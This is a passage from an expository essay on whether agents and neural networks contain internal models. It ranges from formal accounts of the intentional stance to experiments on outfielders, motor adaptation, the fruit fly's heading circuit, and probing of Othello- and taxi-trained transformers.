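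The observer chooses among the consistent maps, but how the agent and lamp change determines which maps are consistent. If the agent stayed in state A forever, nobody could consistently credit it with knowing which side the lamp is on. Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in counting the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system. This seems right, and it answers the participant in the 2009 discussion who thought that properties are merely in the interpretation.

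These facts are partly about a system's inner states, because a belief map assigns beliefs to those states. The two boxes on the toy train light their lamps at exactly the same times, but an observer can interpret only the peg box, with its peg at notch 2, as certain that the train is at station 2. Two "go" signals return the toggle box's switch to the same position while the train moves from station 0 to station 2, so any belief that allows one of these stations must allow the other. Behaviourally equivalent systems can therefore support different as-if beliefs. Someone who accepts premise 3 can't use this theorem to say which belief map fits a sealed box without first guessing about its inner states.

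### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) takes a different approach that doesn't refer to a system's inner states. It describes a theorist who knows only how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs. If this behaviour is the best possible way to achieve some goal in some environment, the theorist may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system. The goal is always to maximize the chance that a certain event, called success, happens at least once. The system may not be able to tell whether it has happened.

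Every system can be interpreted in this way, although the result may be trivial. If the behaviour involves no randomness, some combination of environment and goal even makes it the *only* optimal behaviour. For the toggle box, suppose that a hidden judge ends the game in failure as soon as the lamp is wrong. The box behaves as if it believed in this judge and wanted to satisfy him. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove the general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They also prove the converse, that random behaviour is never uniquely optimal, because a system that tosses a coin between two actions could have done equally well by always choosing one of them.

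McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of no-go theorem for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for something, because every system without randomness passes that test. Compression does give a reason to reject the hidden judge. Describing what he demands requires describing the box's whole behaviour, so attributing a belief in him to the box only makes the description longer. They also doubt that such attributions are ever likely to be useful, but admit that their framework provides no way to determine which attributions are better.

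Their account of how attributed beliefs change over time is more surprising. Suppose someone wants at least one letter to reach a friend, who is 90 per cent likely to be at her old address and has otherwise moved to a new one. The sender can post two letters, gets no replies, and knows that the post is reliable. The sender should post the first letter to the old address and the second to the new one. If the friend is at the old address, the first letter has already reached her, so the second matters only if she has moved.

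An observer who saw only the second letter might conclude that the sender was sure the friend had moved, when the sender still thinks this only 10 per cent likely. The framework of McGregor and colleagues allows the observer to attribute that certainty. They prove that the attributed beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule, provided that each update also treats success as not yet having happened, whether or not it has. They call this value-laden filtering. It describes the sender's behaviour consistently but gets the sender's actual opinion badly wrong.

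The framework also does not represent the form of a belief. Someone may believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without having considered that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both describe the same state of the jar. McGregor and colleagues think that representing this difference requires an account of how the system processes information, and that explaining the system's delays and errors would require one too.

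In *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) give a more positive argument for attributing goals to a system without looking inside it. They imagine a scientist who has no concept of minds. In her experiment, a ball rolls down a rough slope and falls through one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. A small blob sits on the floor nearby. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob is directly under the correct chute within five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. Suppose this speed is 2 centimetres a second. Three seconds into a successful trial, the blob has at most two seconds left to arrive, so it must be within 4 centimetres of the correct chute, and therefore on that chute's side of a line midway between the two.

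The scientist has predicted what the blob will do soon from where it will end up later, which is how people reason about goals. She needs a concept like belief when she also knows what can influence the blob. Suppose something diverts the ball to the other chute, and this could not have affected the blob. She should then expect the blob to go where the ball would otherwise have fallen. The imagined course of events plays the role of a false belief. This example is good support for the real-pattern reading, because a person with no prior interest in minds would find the pattern useful, but it does not show what is inside the blob.

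### Comparing agents with devices

If every system can be described as an agent, one can still ask whether that is the better description. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly, by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and apply Bayes' theorem:

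P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the devices. Higher probabilities correspond to shorter codes, so comparing M_g with M_d shows whether the behaviour is compressed better by describing the system as an agent or as a device.

A falling stone counts as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground still leaves the curve of its path to be explained. The Go program AlphaGo counts as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the very long list of numbers that makes up its policy network. Orseau and colleagues point out that this holds even when the network reacts to the board without searching ahead, so calling something an agent in their sense does not imply that it plans. They treat the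 thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on what is directly ahead and the direction of its last move. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The method classified the triangle as a device when it followed walls or went in circles, and as an agent when it headed for a balloon, even if it occasionally switched to a different one.

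These are sensible verdicts, but Orseau and colleagues chose the four goals in advance, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose that the triangle takes ten steps straight down a corridor, with an empty cell ahead each time, and that the red balloon is at the far end while the others are behind it. Their basic formulas, which ignore changes of goal, give these probabilities for the ten steps:

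agent: 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44

device: (3! × 10!)/13! = 1/286

The factor of 1/4 is the prior probability of wanting the red balloon. With this factor, the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87 per cent. If the list contained 1,000 equally likely goals and only the red balloon fit the route, the factor would be 1/1,000, and this probability would fall to about 2.5 per cent even though the triangle and its route were the same.

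One could avoid choosing goals by hand by considering every goal that a computer program can express and giving shorter programs more weight. But a device's program can include a general planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a planner of fixed length. The agent description's advantage can therefore never exceed this constant, no matter how long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. Since agent descriptions are not penalized for the time spent planning, almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals, but the size of that penalty seems rather arbitrary.

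The method also treats mistakes as random. A weak chess player tries to win but repeatedly overlooks the same kinds of threat. An account of what the player fails to notice would predict the losing moves much better than one that assumes a perfect player with a certain rate of random error. That account would require the observer to attribute limited or false beliefs to the player, and choosing those is harder than choosing four balloons.

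The comparison is still a reasonable way to measure whether one description is more efficient than another for a given observer with a given list of hypotheses. It measures a pattern in behaviour relative to that observer and that list, and Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective.

### The same dispute in cognitive science

Psychologists often explain people's judgements by showing that they resemble the conclusions of someone who starts with certain prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized much of this work in 2011, and *The Bayesian boom* (2014) summarizes their criticisms. They thought the models were too flexible, because researchers generally didn't check them against mental processes or measurements of the environment. They also found it unclear what the models implied about psychology, considered Bayes' rule itself too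 simple to be interesting, and thought many of the models repeated existing accounts of mechanisms.

The most serious objection to an as-if model is that it leaves the modeller too much freedom. The hourly thermostat behaved as if it either distrusted its sensor or disliked using energy, and its outputs were consistent with both. A psychologist who can choose both the prior probabilities and the penalties for errors can fit many judgements in the same way. Measuring how often things happen in people's surroundings removes some of that freedom.

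Nick Chater and other leading Bayesian researchers replied that Jones and Love were attacking a position nobody held. They said that Bayesian cognitive science was already concerned with environments, mental algorithms and eventually brain circuits. If so, they accept that a Bayesian model's fit to people's answers doesn't establish the mechanism that produces those answers. The argument has continued over the more ambitious claim that the brain itself performs Bayesian inference. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) refers to "mathematical fictions that never quite mapped to biological reality". This criticism damages a hypothesis about mechanism, but it matters little under Friedman's view that models should be judged by their predictions.

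Karl Friston's free energy principle has caused a similar argument on a larger scale. Roughly, it holds that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings will look as if it is minimizing the mismatch between its sensory input and a model of the world. McGregor and colleagues allow every belief that fits, but they note that researchers working on the principle usually look for one privileged belief state that relates to the system's actual or typical environment. That relation gives those researchers a reason to reject an observer's claim that the lamp agent is trying to avoid the lamp while pointing at it every second.

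Jelle Bruineberg and co-authors criticized the principle in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that once you know the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside. They accepted it as a tool for analysing a scientist's model, but objected to treating it as a real boundary between an organism and the world, or drawing conclusions about minds from it, without assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

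Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston responded to the general complaint that users of the free energy principle confuse the map with the territory. They argued that the principle is openly a scientist's model of things that look as if they were modelling their surroundings, so using it properly doesn't confuse the two. This is a good defence of the principle as a description of a pattern, but a neuroscientist who wants to say that particular cells encode predictions and others encode errors still has to find those cells.

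## Experiments on people and animals

Inspecting a person's brain directly is difficult, so psychologists have mostly looked for internal models by changing a task in ways that should reveal one. They have done this for decades with people catching balls or reaching against unexpected forces, and they still disagree about the results. The evidence about a fruit fly's sense of direction is clearer, because neuroscientists can watch and disturb the cells that track which way the fly is facing.

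### The geometry of a fly ball

A baseball outfielder sees a small, distant ball leave the bat and usually runs to about the right place. The obvious explanation is that the fielder predicts where the ball will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes Saxberg's version of this idea, in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, uses them to run an internal simulation of its flight, and runs to the predicted landing point.

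In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that the fielder could manage with much less. Suppose a ball stays in the air for four seconds, travels horizontally at 15 metres a second and lands 60 metres from the bat. Ignoring air resistance and taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, its height above the fielder's eyes is 15 metres after one second, 20 after two and 15 after three. Dividing this height by the horizontal distance to the fielder gives the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up:

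| Fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m from the bat (ball will land behind) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 m from the bat (ball will land here) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 75 m from the bat (ball will land in front) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation rises by the same amount every second. If the fielder is too close to the bat, the tangent rises faster and faster, and if the fielder is too far away, its rise slows down. This holds for any fly ball if air resistance is ignored. If the flight lasts T seconds, the ball's height at time t is (g/2)·t·(T − t), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. The tangent is the height divided by this distance, so (T − t) cancels and leaves gt/(2v), which grows steadily with time.

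A fielder can therefore run backwards whenever the rise speeds up and forwards whenever it slows down. Someone who starts at 75 metres and runs in at a constant 3.75 metres a second sees the tangent rise steadily by 0.27 a second and arrives at the same time as the ball. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. It is a controller with a reference of zero acceleration, and it does not use values for gravity or for the ball's speed or distance.

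To catch a ball hit to one side, a fielder needs a second rule for sideways movement. McLeod, Reed and Dienes simulated a fielder who follows a two-part strategy of this kind and found that its path was indistinguishable from those of real fielders. But a fielder who predicted the landing point might run a similar path, so the match shows only that the simple strategy is sufficient to produce such paths.

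### Balls that break the laws of physics

In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) distinguished between the theories by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. They tested 12 experienced players, eight from baseball and four from softball according to Brown University (2010). The players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square, while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves (Brown Alumni Magazine, *How to Catch a Fly Ball*, 2010).

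Such a change can show which method a fielder is using. Suppose that the ball in the example reaches its highest point and then falls at a steady 10 metres a second instead of accelerating. It still lands after four seconds at the 60-metre mark, but for a fielder waiting there, the tangent stops rising and stays at 0.67. A fielder who predicted the landing point at the start and trusted the prediction would stay put, while one who was cancelling optical acceleration would notice the sudden slowing and run forwards, away from the right place.

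The players' movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation, but not the prediction of a landing point or a third theory in which fielders run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line. Fink and his co-authors concluded that perception guides the running "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2010).

In *How soccer players head the ball* (2008), McLeod, Reed and colleagues made a similar change for footballers, switching the ball from a nearly parabolic path to a straight one. The players adjusted so that their gaze again rose at close to its earlier rate. The researchers took this as support for control by feedback, and also as a sign that the players remembered how the rate should change during a flight. Kennaway could call that remembered pattern a reference, but it is still something the players must have learned about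 how balls fly.

These experiments are strong evidence that fielders don't rely on a single prediction made at launch, but weaker evidence that they don't keep revising one. In the example, a waiting fielder who recalculated just after the ball began its strange descent would see it 20 metres up and already falling at 10 metres a second. Assuming ordinary gravity, they would expect it to land about 11 metres in front of them, and they would run forwards too.

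### A catcher that does have a model

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, programmed a simulated catcher that plans its movements. The catcher contains equations for the ball's flight and for its own running, with limits based on Usain Bolt's sprint times. It sees the ball most accurately when looking straight at it. At each step, it estimates where the ball is, chooses the sequence of movements that best balances the chance of a catch against effort and uncertainty, carries out the first movement, then plans again.

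When a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from the landing point, the movements the program planned satisfied all four rules of thumb that psychologists had proposed. For instance, the tangent of the viewing angle rose steadily, and the direction of the ball stayed constant to within about five degrees. An observer who wanted the shortest description of the catcher's path would probably choose the acceleration rule, although the program contains a model of the ball and not that rule.

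The researchers built the internal model into their simulated catcher and collected no new data from people. A human fielder might have learned the same movements through practice alone, without an internal model. The result therefore removes one argument against internal models, that people who follow the acceleration rule cannot be predicting anything, but it gives little direct reason to think that people have one.

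When the simulated ball went over the catcher's head too fast to reach by running backwards, the best plan was to turn away, sprint, and look back later. The heuristics failed badly in these cases. Belousov and colleagues quote the physicist Peter Brancazio's remark that the best outfielders can turn their backs on the ball, run to the landing point and wait for it there. Nobody can cancel the optical acceleration of a ball they aren't looking at, so a controlled test of this skill would be more informative than another test with the ball in full view.

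### Changing gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, found another way to separate the accounts. Their model of the fielder combines what the eye receives with two constants, the ball's size and the strength of gravity, to calculate how long the ball will stay up and where it will land. It updates both figures as the fielder runs. Under ordinary gravity, the model's predictions are almost the same as those of optical acceleration cancellation, including in the conditions that Fink and colleagues used, so Aguado and López-Moliner made gravity 10 per cent weaker or stronger in virtual reality.

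Suppose a ball stays up for 3.5 seconds under the stronger gravity. Its upward launch speed must be about 18.9 metres a second, and a ball launched at that speed under ordinary gravity would stay up for 3.85 seconds. A fielder who assumed ordinary gravity would therefore think they had more time than they did. A fielder who used only the optical rule would not make that assumption and would respond differently.

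Twelve people took part, and the analysis included 11 of them, with 900 trials each. The ball started 40 metres away and came down three metres from where the person had been standing. It vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and the person pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height. Under stronger gravity, people's paths bent away from the ball, as expected if they overestimated the time left. The optical rule implied the opposite shift, and adding adjustable parameters did not correct this. The best-fitting model gave ordinary gravity a weight of 19 per cent and the simulated gravity 81 per cent. For the button presses, made after the ball had vanished, a weight of about half for ordinary gravity fitted better.

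This is good evidence that people use some information about gravity, although 11 people is a small sample and the losing rule still accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation in running speed. It is not clear evidence of an internal simulation, because the model is a formula that calculates a landing point directly from a few visible quantities, and Aguado and López-Moliner leave open the possibility that the eye could detect the altered gravity without any stored belief about it.

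A ball is harder to intercept without prediction when it is hidden. In *Catching What We Can't See*, Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012) asked people to intercept fly balls that disappeared from view. People who had never seen the experiment's unusual trajectories made errors consistent with assuming ordinary gravity, while those who had watched them in full also used what they had learned. People who can extrapolate the path of a hidden ball have at least some capacity for offline running. They may not use it when the ball is visible, since watching the ball is usually more accurate than remembering it.

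Looking inside the brain has added little so far. In 2005 Iole Indovina and colleagues scanned people who were lying still and found that brain areas involved in balance responded more to objects that accelerated as they would under gravity. That fits the idea that the brain treats gravity specially, but it doesn't show what guides a running fielder.

### Reaching against a force

In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to hold the handle of a robot arm and reach for targets while the robot pushed on their hands. The push depended on how the hand was moving. In the usual version of the task, the robot pushes sideways, and harder the faster the hand moves. According to *The influence of catch trials on the consolidation of motor memory*, people typically reach in nearly straight lines before the force begins, their paths become hooked when it starts, and the paths straighten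 again with practice.

*Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia* reproduces figures from one such experiment, with 14-centimetre reaches. Errors were within about 3 millimetres at first, jumped to as much as 30 when the robot began pushing, and fell almost to zero within about 25 reaches. When the robot stopped pushing, people missed in the opposite direction. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi had found the same after-effect and took it as evidence that people had learned an internal model of the force.

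The after-effect rules out some simpler explanations. If people had only stiffened their arms, or only corrected each push after feeling it, they would have reached fairly straight once the force was gone, because there was no longer a push to resist or correct. They must have learned to push back in advance.

People also learn when to push against a force. In *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*, Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010) had a robot apply a force that lagged 50 milliseconds behind the hand's speed for one group. When the robot unexpectedly left the force out, that group's hands deviated later than those of people who had learned an immediate force. The researchers took this to mean that the group expected the delayed force.

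But a person could learn to push without predicting what the hand will do. An integral controller that heats a room stores a correction for the cold without predicting the temperature, and if the cold suddenly stops, that correction makes the room too warm for a while. Whether the people in these experiments have a model therefore depends partly on whether such a stored correction counts as one, and partly on what else they learned.

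Researchers who study movement distinguish several things a person might learn. A *forward model*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's terms, predicts sensations from a copy of a motor command, as Grush's emulators do. An *inverse model* gives the command needed to produce a desired result. Forward models would be useful because the senses are slow. Signals about a limb's position take about 50 milliseconds to arrive, and visual signals take about 100. The Smith predictor compensates for the same kind of delay when water flows through a long pipe.

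The standard theory is that people learn a new force or visual distortion by updating a forward model, which they then use to plan the next movement. The rival theory, direct policy learning, is that errors adjust the motor commands directly. Each miss to the right shifts the next movement to the left, without needing to predict where the hand will go. Both theories imply after-effects when the force or distortion is removed.

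The detailed shape of the after-effects has not shown whether people use a forward prediction to adapt, either. In *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, simulations of classical models, which assume that people learn by changing how they select actions, produced after-effects that nearly mirrored the first errors. The paths of 22 participants lacked this symmetry. That counts against those models, but others might fit, with or without a forward prediction.

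### The mirror experiment

Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, looked for a case where updating a forward model and adjusting commands directly would lead to different behaviour. They mirrored what people saw, so that moving a hand left moved an on-screen cursor right. They studied *implicit* adaptation, the part of the adjustment that people make without intending to.

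Suppose someone aiming straight ahead misses by 2 centimetres to the left, but the cursor appears 2 centimetres to the right. If the error directly shifts the next command to the left by half the apparent miss, the hand lands 3 centimetres to the left on the next try and 4.5 on the one after, so the usual correction makes the error worse. If the experimenters had instead moved the cursor 2 centimetres to the right of an accurate hand, the same correction would have halved the error each time.

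In three experiments with 47 people, implicit adaptation did increase the errors. This alone was not decisive, because learning a forward model could also go wrong under such a strange reversal, though in a different way. The pattern of errors over time and across targets matched direct policy learning, not the forward-model theory.

The result shows how a well-chosen change can separate two accounts that agree on ordinary tasks. It is limited evidence about force fields, since the experiments altered what people saw and not the forces on their arms. Hadjiosif and colleagues accepted clear evidence that the brain uses forward models to keep track of the body, and disputed only whether it uses them to plan movements. Their view is therefore compatible with the brain containing an internal model of the arm.

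People's deliberate attempts to cope with the mirror may have interfered with their implicit learning. *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system* reports a study that isolated implicit learning and found that it still went in the wrong direction, as if the mirror were a rotation. This supports the original finding, although the implicit system did not treat mirrors and rotations exactly alike.

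Other results support a role for prediction. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked people to move a cursor by pressing on a handle that stayed still. In the test trials, the cursor followed a fixed path rotated away from the target, and people adapted despite instructions to ignore it. Since the hand never moved, the researchers argued that the error signal depended partly on a prediction made from the command to the muscles. This seems plausible, but both sides could be partly right. The prediction might serve only to detect the error, which could then adjust the commands directly.

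In *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed a different explanation, in which adaptation realigns the felt position of the hand. Haith co-authored that paper too, so the same researcher has worked on competing explanations. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argued that findings conflict because implicit adaptation has several components with different purposes. If so, the brain may use a model for some of these components and not for others.

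Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviour. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, tend to adapt poorly to new forces. This helps to locate the learning but doesn't show whether the cerebellum supplies a prediction or a correction. To find out, researchers would need to identify cells whose activity matches the expected result of a command, then disturb those cells and see whether the next movement changes.

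### The fruit fly's compass

Neuroscientists have come much closer to doing this in fruit flies. A fly that keeps walking towards a landmark after the landmark disappears must have stored something about its direction, since nothing in view distinguishes that direction from any other. Behaviour alone doesn't show what the fly stores, which might be an angle, a list of recent turns, or a command to keep the legs moving evenly.

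In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman published recordings from the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes their method. They held the fly's head still under a microscope that measured activity in its brain cells, while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. The ball's movements controlled a pattern on a surrounding screen of lights, so the pattern moved as it would have if the fly had been turning. The cells they recorded divide the ring into 16 wedges. At any moment, about five or six neighbouring wedges were more active than the rest, and this bump of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned.

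In darkness, the bump persisted and still moved when the fly turned. According to *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, the fly presumably updates the bump using signals about its own movements, such as copies of the commands to its legs. The paper also explains how a type of circuit called a ring attractor could hold the bump in place. Active cells excite their neighbours and suppress cells further round the ring, so one bump can sustain itself anywhere on the ring, but two bumps suppress each other until only one remains.

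Later recordings suggest how the bump moves. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* compared it with a second bump of activity in another group of cells. In ten flies, the two bumps were within 6 degrees of each other during slow turns. During turns faster than 90 degrees a second, the second bump was more than 15 degrees ahead, as expected if it were pulling the first one round. Swapping the fluorescent dyes between the two groups of cells changed the size of the lead, which at the fastest turns was about 21 degrees with one arrangement and 7 with the other, but the second bump was ahead in both.

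### Moving the bump by hand

A bump that matches the fly's heading might not affect the fly's behavior, like the position of Thobani's rock. To rule this out, researchers have to move the bump without changing the fly's surroundings and see whether the fly's behavior changes, just as one could test a thermostat by pushing its metal strip with a pencil.

In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to activate cells elsewhere on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared, as the ring-attractor theory implied. In 2019 Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues studied flies walking steadily in one direction. When the researchers artificially rotated the bump, the flies slowed and turned in the direction that would bring it back to its earlier position. The flies behaved as though they had gone off course, although only their brain activity had changed.

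These findings meet most of the criteria that engineers and philosophers have proposed for an internal model. The bump's position carries information about the fly's heading. Neighbouring positions correspond to neighbouring directions, and the bump moves round the ring when the fly turns. The fly uses the bump to steer. The bump's position can also be wrong, because errors build up in darkness, but a landmark can correct them when it reappears.

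The bump only partly meets the requirement of running offline, because it works without input from the landmark but still needs signals about the fly's own turns. The experiments give no evidence that a fly can move the bump to try out a turn it has not made. The bump models one angle and how that angle changes, which is more than a thermometer models but much less than a map does.

To read the fly's heading from the bump, an observer has to work out which place on the ring corresponds to a given direction. *Coordination through Inhibition* notes that the bump can start each trial at a random place. After that, a single correction relates the bump's position to the fly's heading until the bump drifts or jumps. An observer can find that correction in a few seconds and then use it to read the heading. A rule this short is very unlikely to fit thousands of turns by accident.

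The recordings don't settle what the bump represents. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* describes it both as representing the direction of the most noticeable visual cue and as an internal compass. These descriptions agree as long as the landmark stays still, but in the experiment the fly's head never turned. The bump was therefore wrong almost all the time if it stands for the fly's direction in the laboratory, but mostly right if it stands for the fly's direction relative to the pattern on the screen. Knowing which cells are active does not resolve this difficulty, which also arose with the thermostat beside a candle.

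## Neural networks trained to predict

Engineers train many artificial neural networks only to predict what comes next in a sequence, which makes these networks an unusually direct test of the argument from prediction. Researchers can read and change every number inside such a network and rerun it from the same starting point as often as they like, whereas neuroscientists can record and disturb only some of the cells in a fly's brain. Researchers can therefore check whether a network that predicts its data very well contains a correct model of whatever produced the data, and whether someone could have known this from its outputs alone.

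### Training as compression

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to reduce the average of −log2 p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains that this average is also the number of bits per token that a code based on the network's predictions would need, so learning to predict text and learning to compress it are the same task. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) confirmed that language models work as general-purpose compressors in practice. Researchers have used text compression as a test of machine intelligence since the 1990s, including in a prize for compressing Wikipedia (*Context Scaling is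 No Free Lunch*, 2026).

The average leaves out the bits needed to describe the network itself. One network discussed below has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 4.7 billion tokens of taxi directions. At 16 bits each, the parameters take 24 billion bits, while a plain listing of the directions would take about 17 billion. Burfoot's scoring rule counts the parameter bits, so this network would score worse than the plain listing even before the bits for the encoded directions were added. A prequential code avoids this problem because a receiver who knows the training procedure can train an identical network while decoding.

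### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player board game played on 64 squares. Each disc a player places must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal from only a list of the moves so far therefore takes some work.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on such lists. It received only the names of the squares in the order of play, with no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorizing games can't explain this,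 because a network trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small program that takes a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and learns to predict something the researcher already knows, such as whether a certain square is empty, black or white. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has an extra stage and can detect more complicated patterns. The linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, but the best nonlinear ones got 1.7 per cent wrong.

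A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The moves determine the state of the board, so a powerful enough probe could itself work out the board from activations that only list the moves. Li and colleagues controlled for this by also probing an untrained network, where even the nonlinear probes got about 25 per cent of the squares wrong. But information added by training may still have no effect on the network's output.

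Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe's output for a disc changed to the other colour, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Changing a disc's colour can change which moves are legal. For example, if three neighbouring squares in a row hold a black disc, a white disc and nothing, Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, this row would no longer make the move legal. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing legal moves and added illegal ones. Without the edits, the average would have been 2.68.

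The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors on average. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would have no statistics for an impossible board.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled the discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes classified 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes that used black and white.

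The two descriptions contain the same information once you know whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so converting one description into the other requires combining the disc's label with whose turn it is in a way that no weighted sum can. The "mine" and "yours" description also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, and the resulting predictions had an average of 0.10 errors. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong description.

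However, the board doesn't explain everything this network does. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the network first got the board right and at which it first got the legal moves right. From about halfway through a game, it sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut based on which squares are empty and what surrounds them could be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, with 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

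*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by jylin04 and co-authors, went further. It argues that the network's internal computations are a large collection of local rules and don't amount to a coherent model of the game. This is compatible with the results of the edits, since some local rules could work out the state of each square and others could then use it. The remaining dispute is about how orderly a computation has to be to count as a model. The network has a model of the board if any correspondence that it uses is enough, but not if a model requires one general procedure for trapping discs that applies everywhere on the board.

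### Legal turns and an impossible map

A program can make legal moves without storing anything about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

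Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination, and the compass direction of each turn. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly varied street lengths, and a third on random walks. For all three, the turn predicted as most likely was almost always legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new origin-destination pairs, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations in 91 per cent of cases.

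Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a network treats two histories the same way when they lead to the same state. Suppose one taxi drives a block north and then a block east, another drives east and then north, and both arrive at the same corner with the same destination. Any route from there that is legal for one taxi is also legal for the other. For pairs of histories like these, they generated continuations that the network accepted after one history and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. This same-state test relies on a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode that is closely related to Moore's work on sealed machines. Telling two states apart may take a long sequence of inputs, so checking one turn at a time can miss a difference that only appears ten turns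 later.

The true map scores 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on varied routes 0.05, and the one trained on random walks 0.50. (Vafa and colleagues call this a measure of "compression", but it concerns the merging of histories and doesn't count bits.)

They also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each network's routes. The random-walk network's map had streets pointing in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone could not explain the flaws in the network's map.

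The problem appeared in practice when the researchers forced detours. While a network was giving directions, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one that still left a route to the destination. When they replaced one turn in a hundred at random, the proportion of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the network trained on shortest routes. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were replaced at random, but only 51 per cent of the time when three-quarters were replaced with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability.

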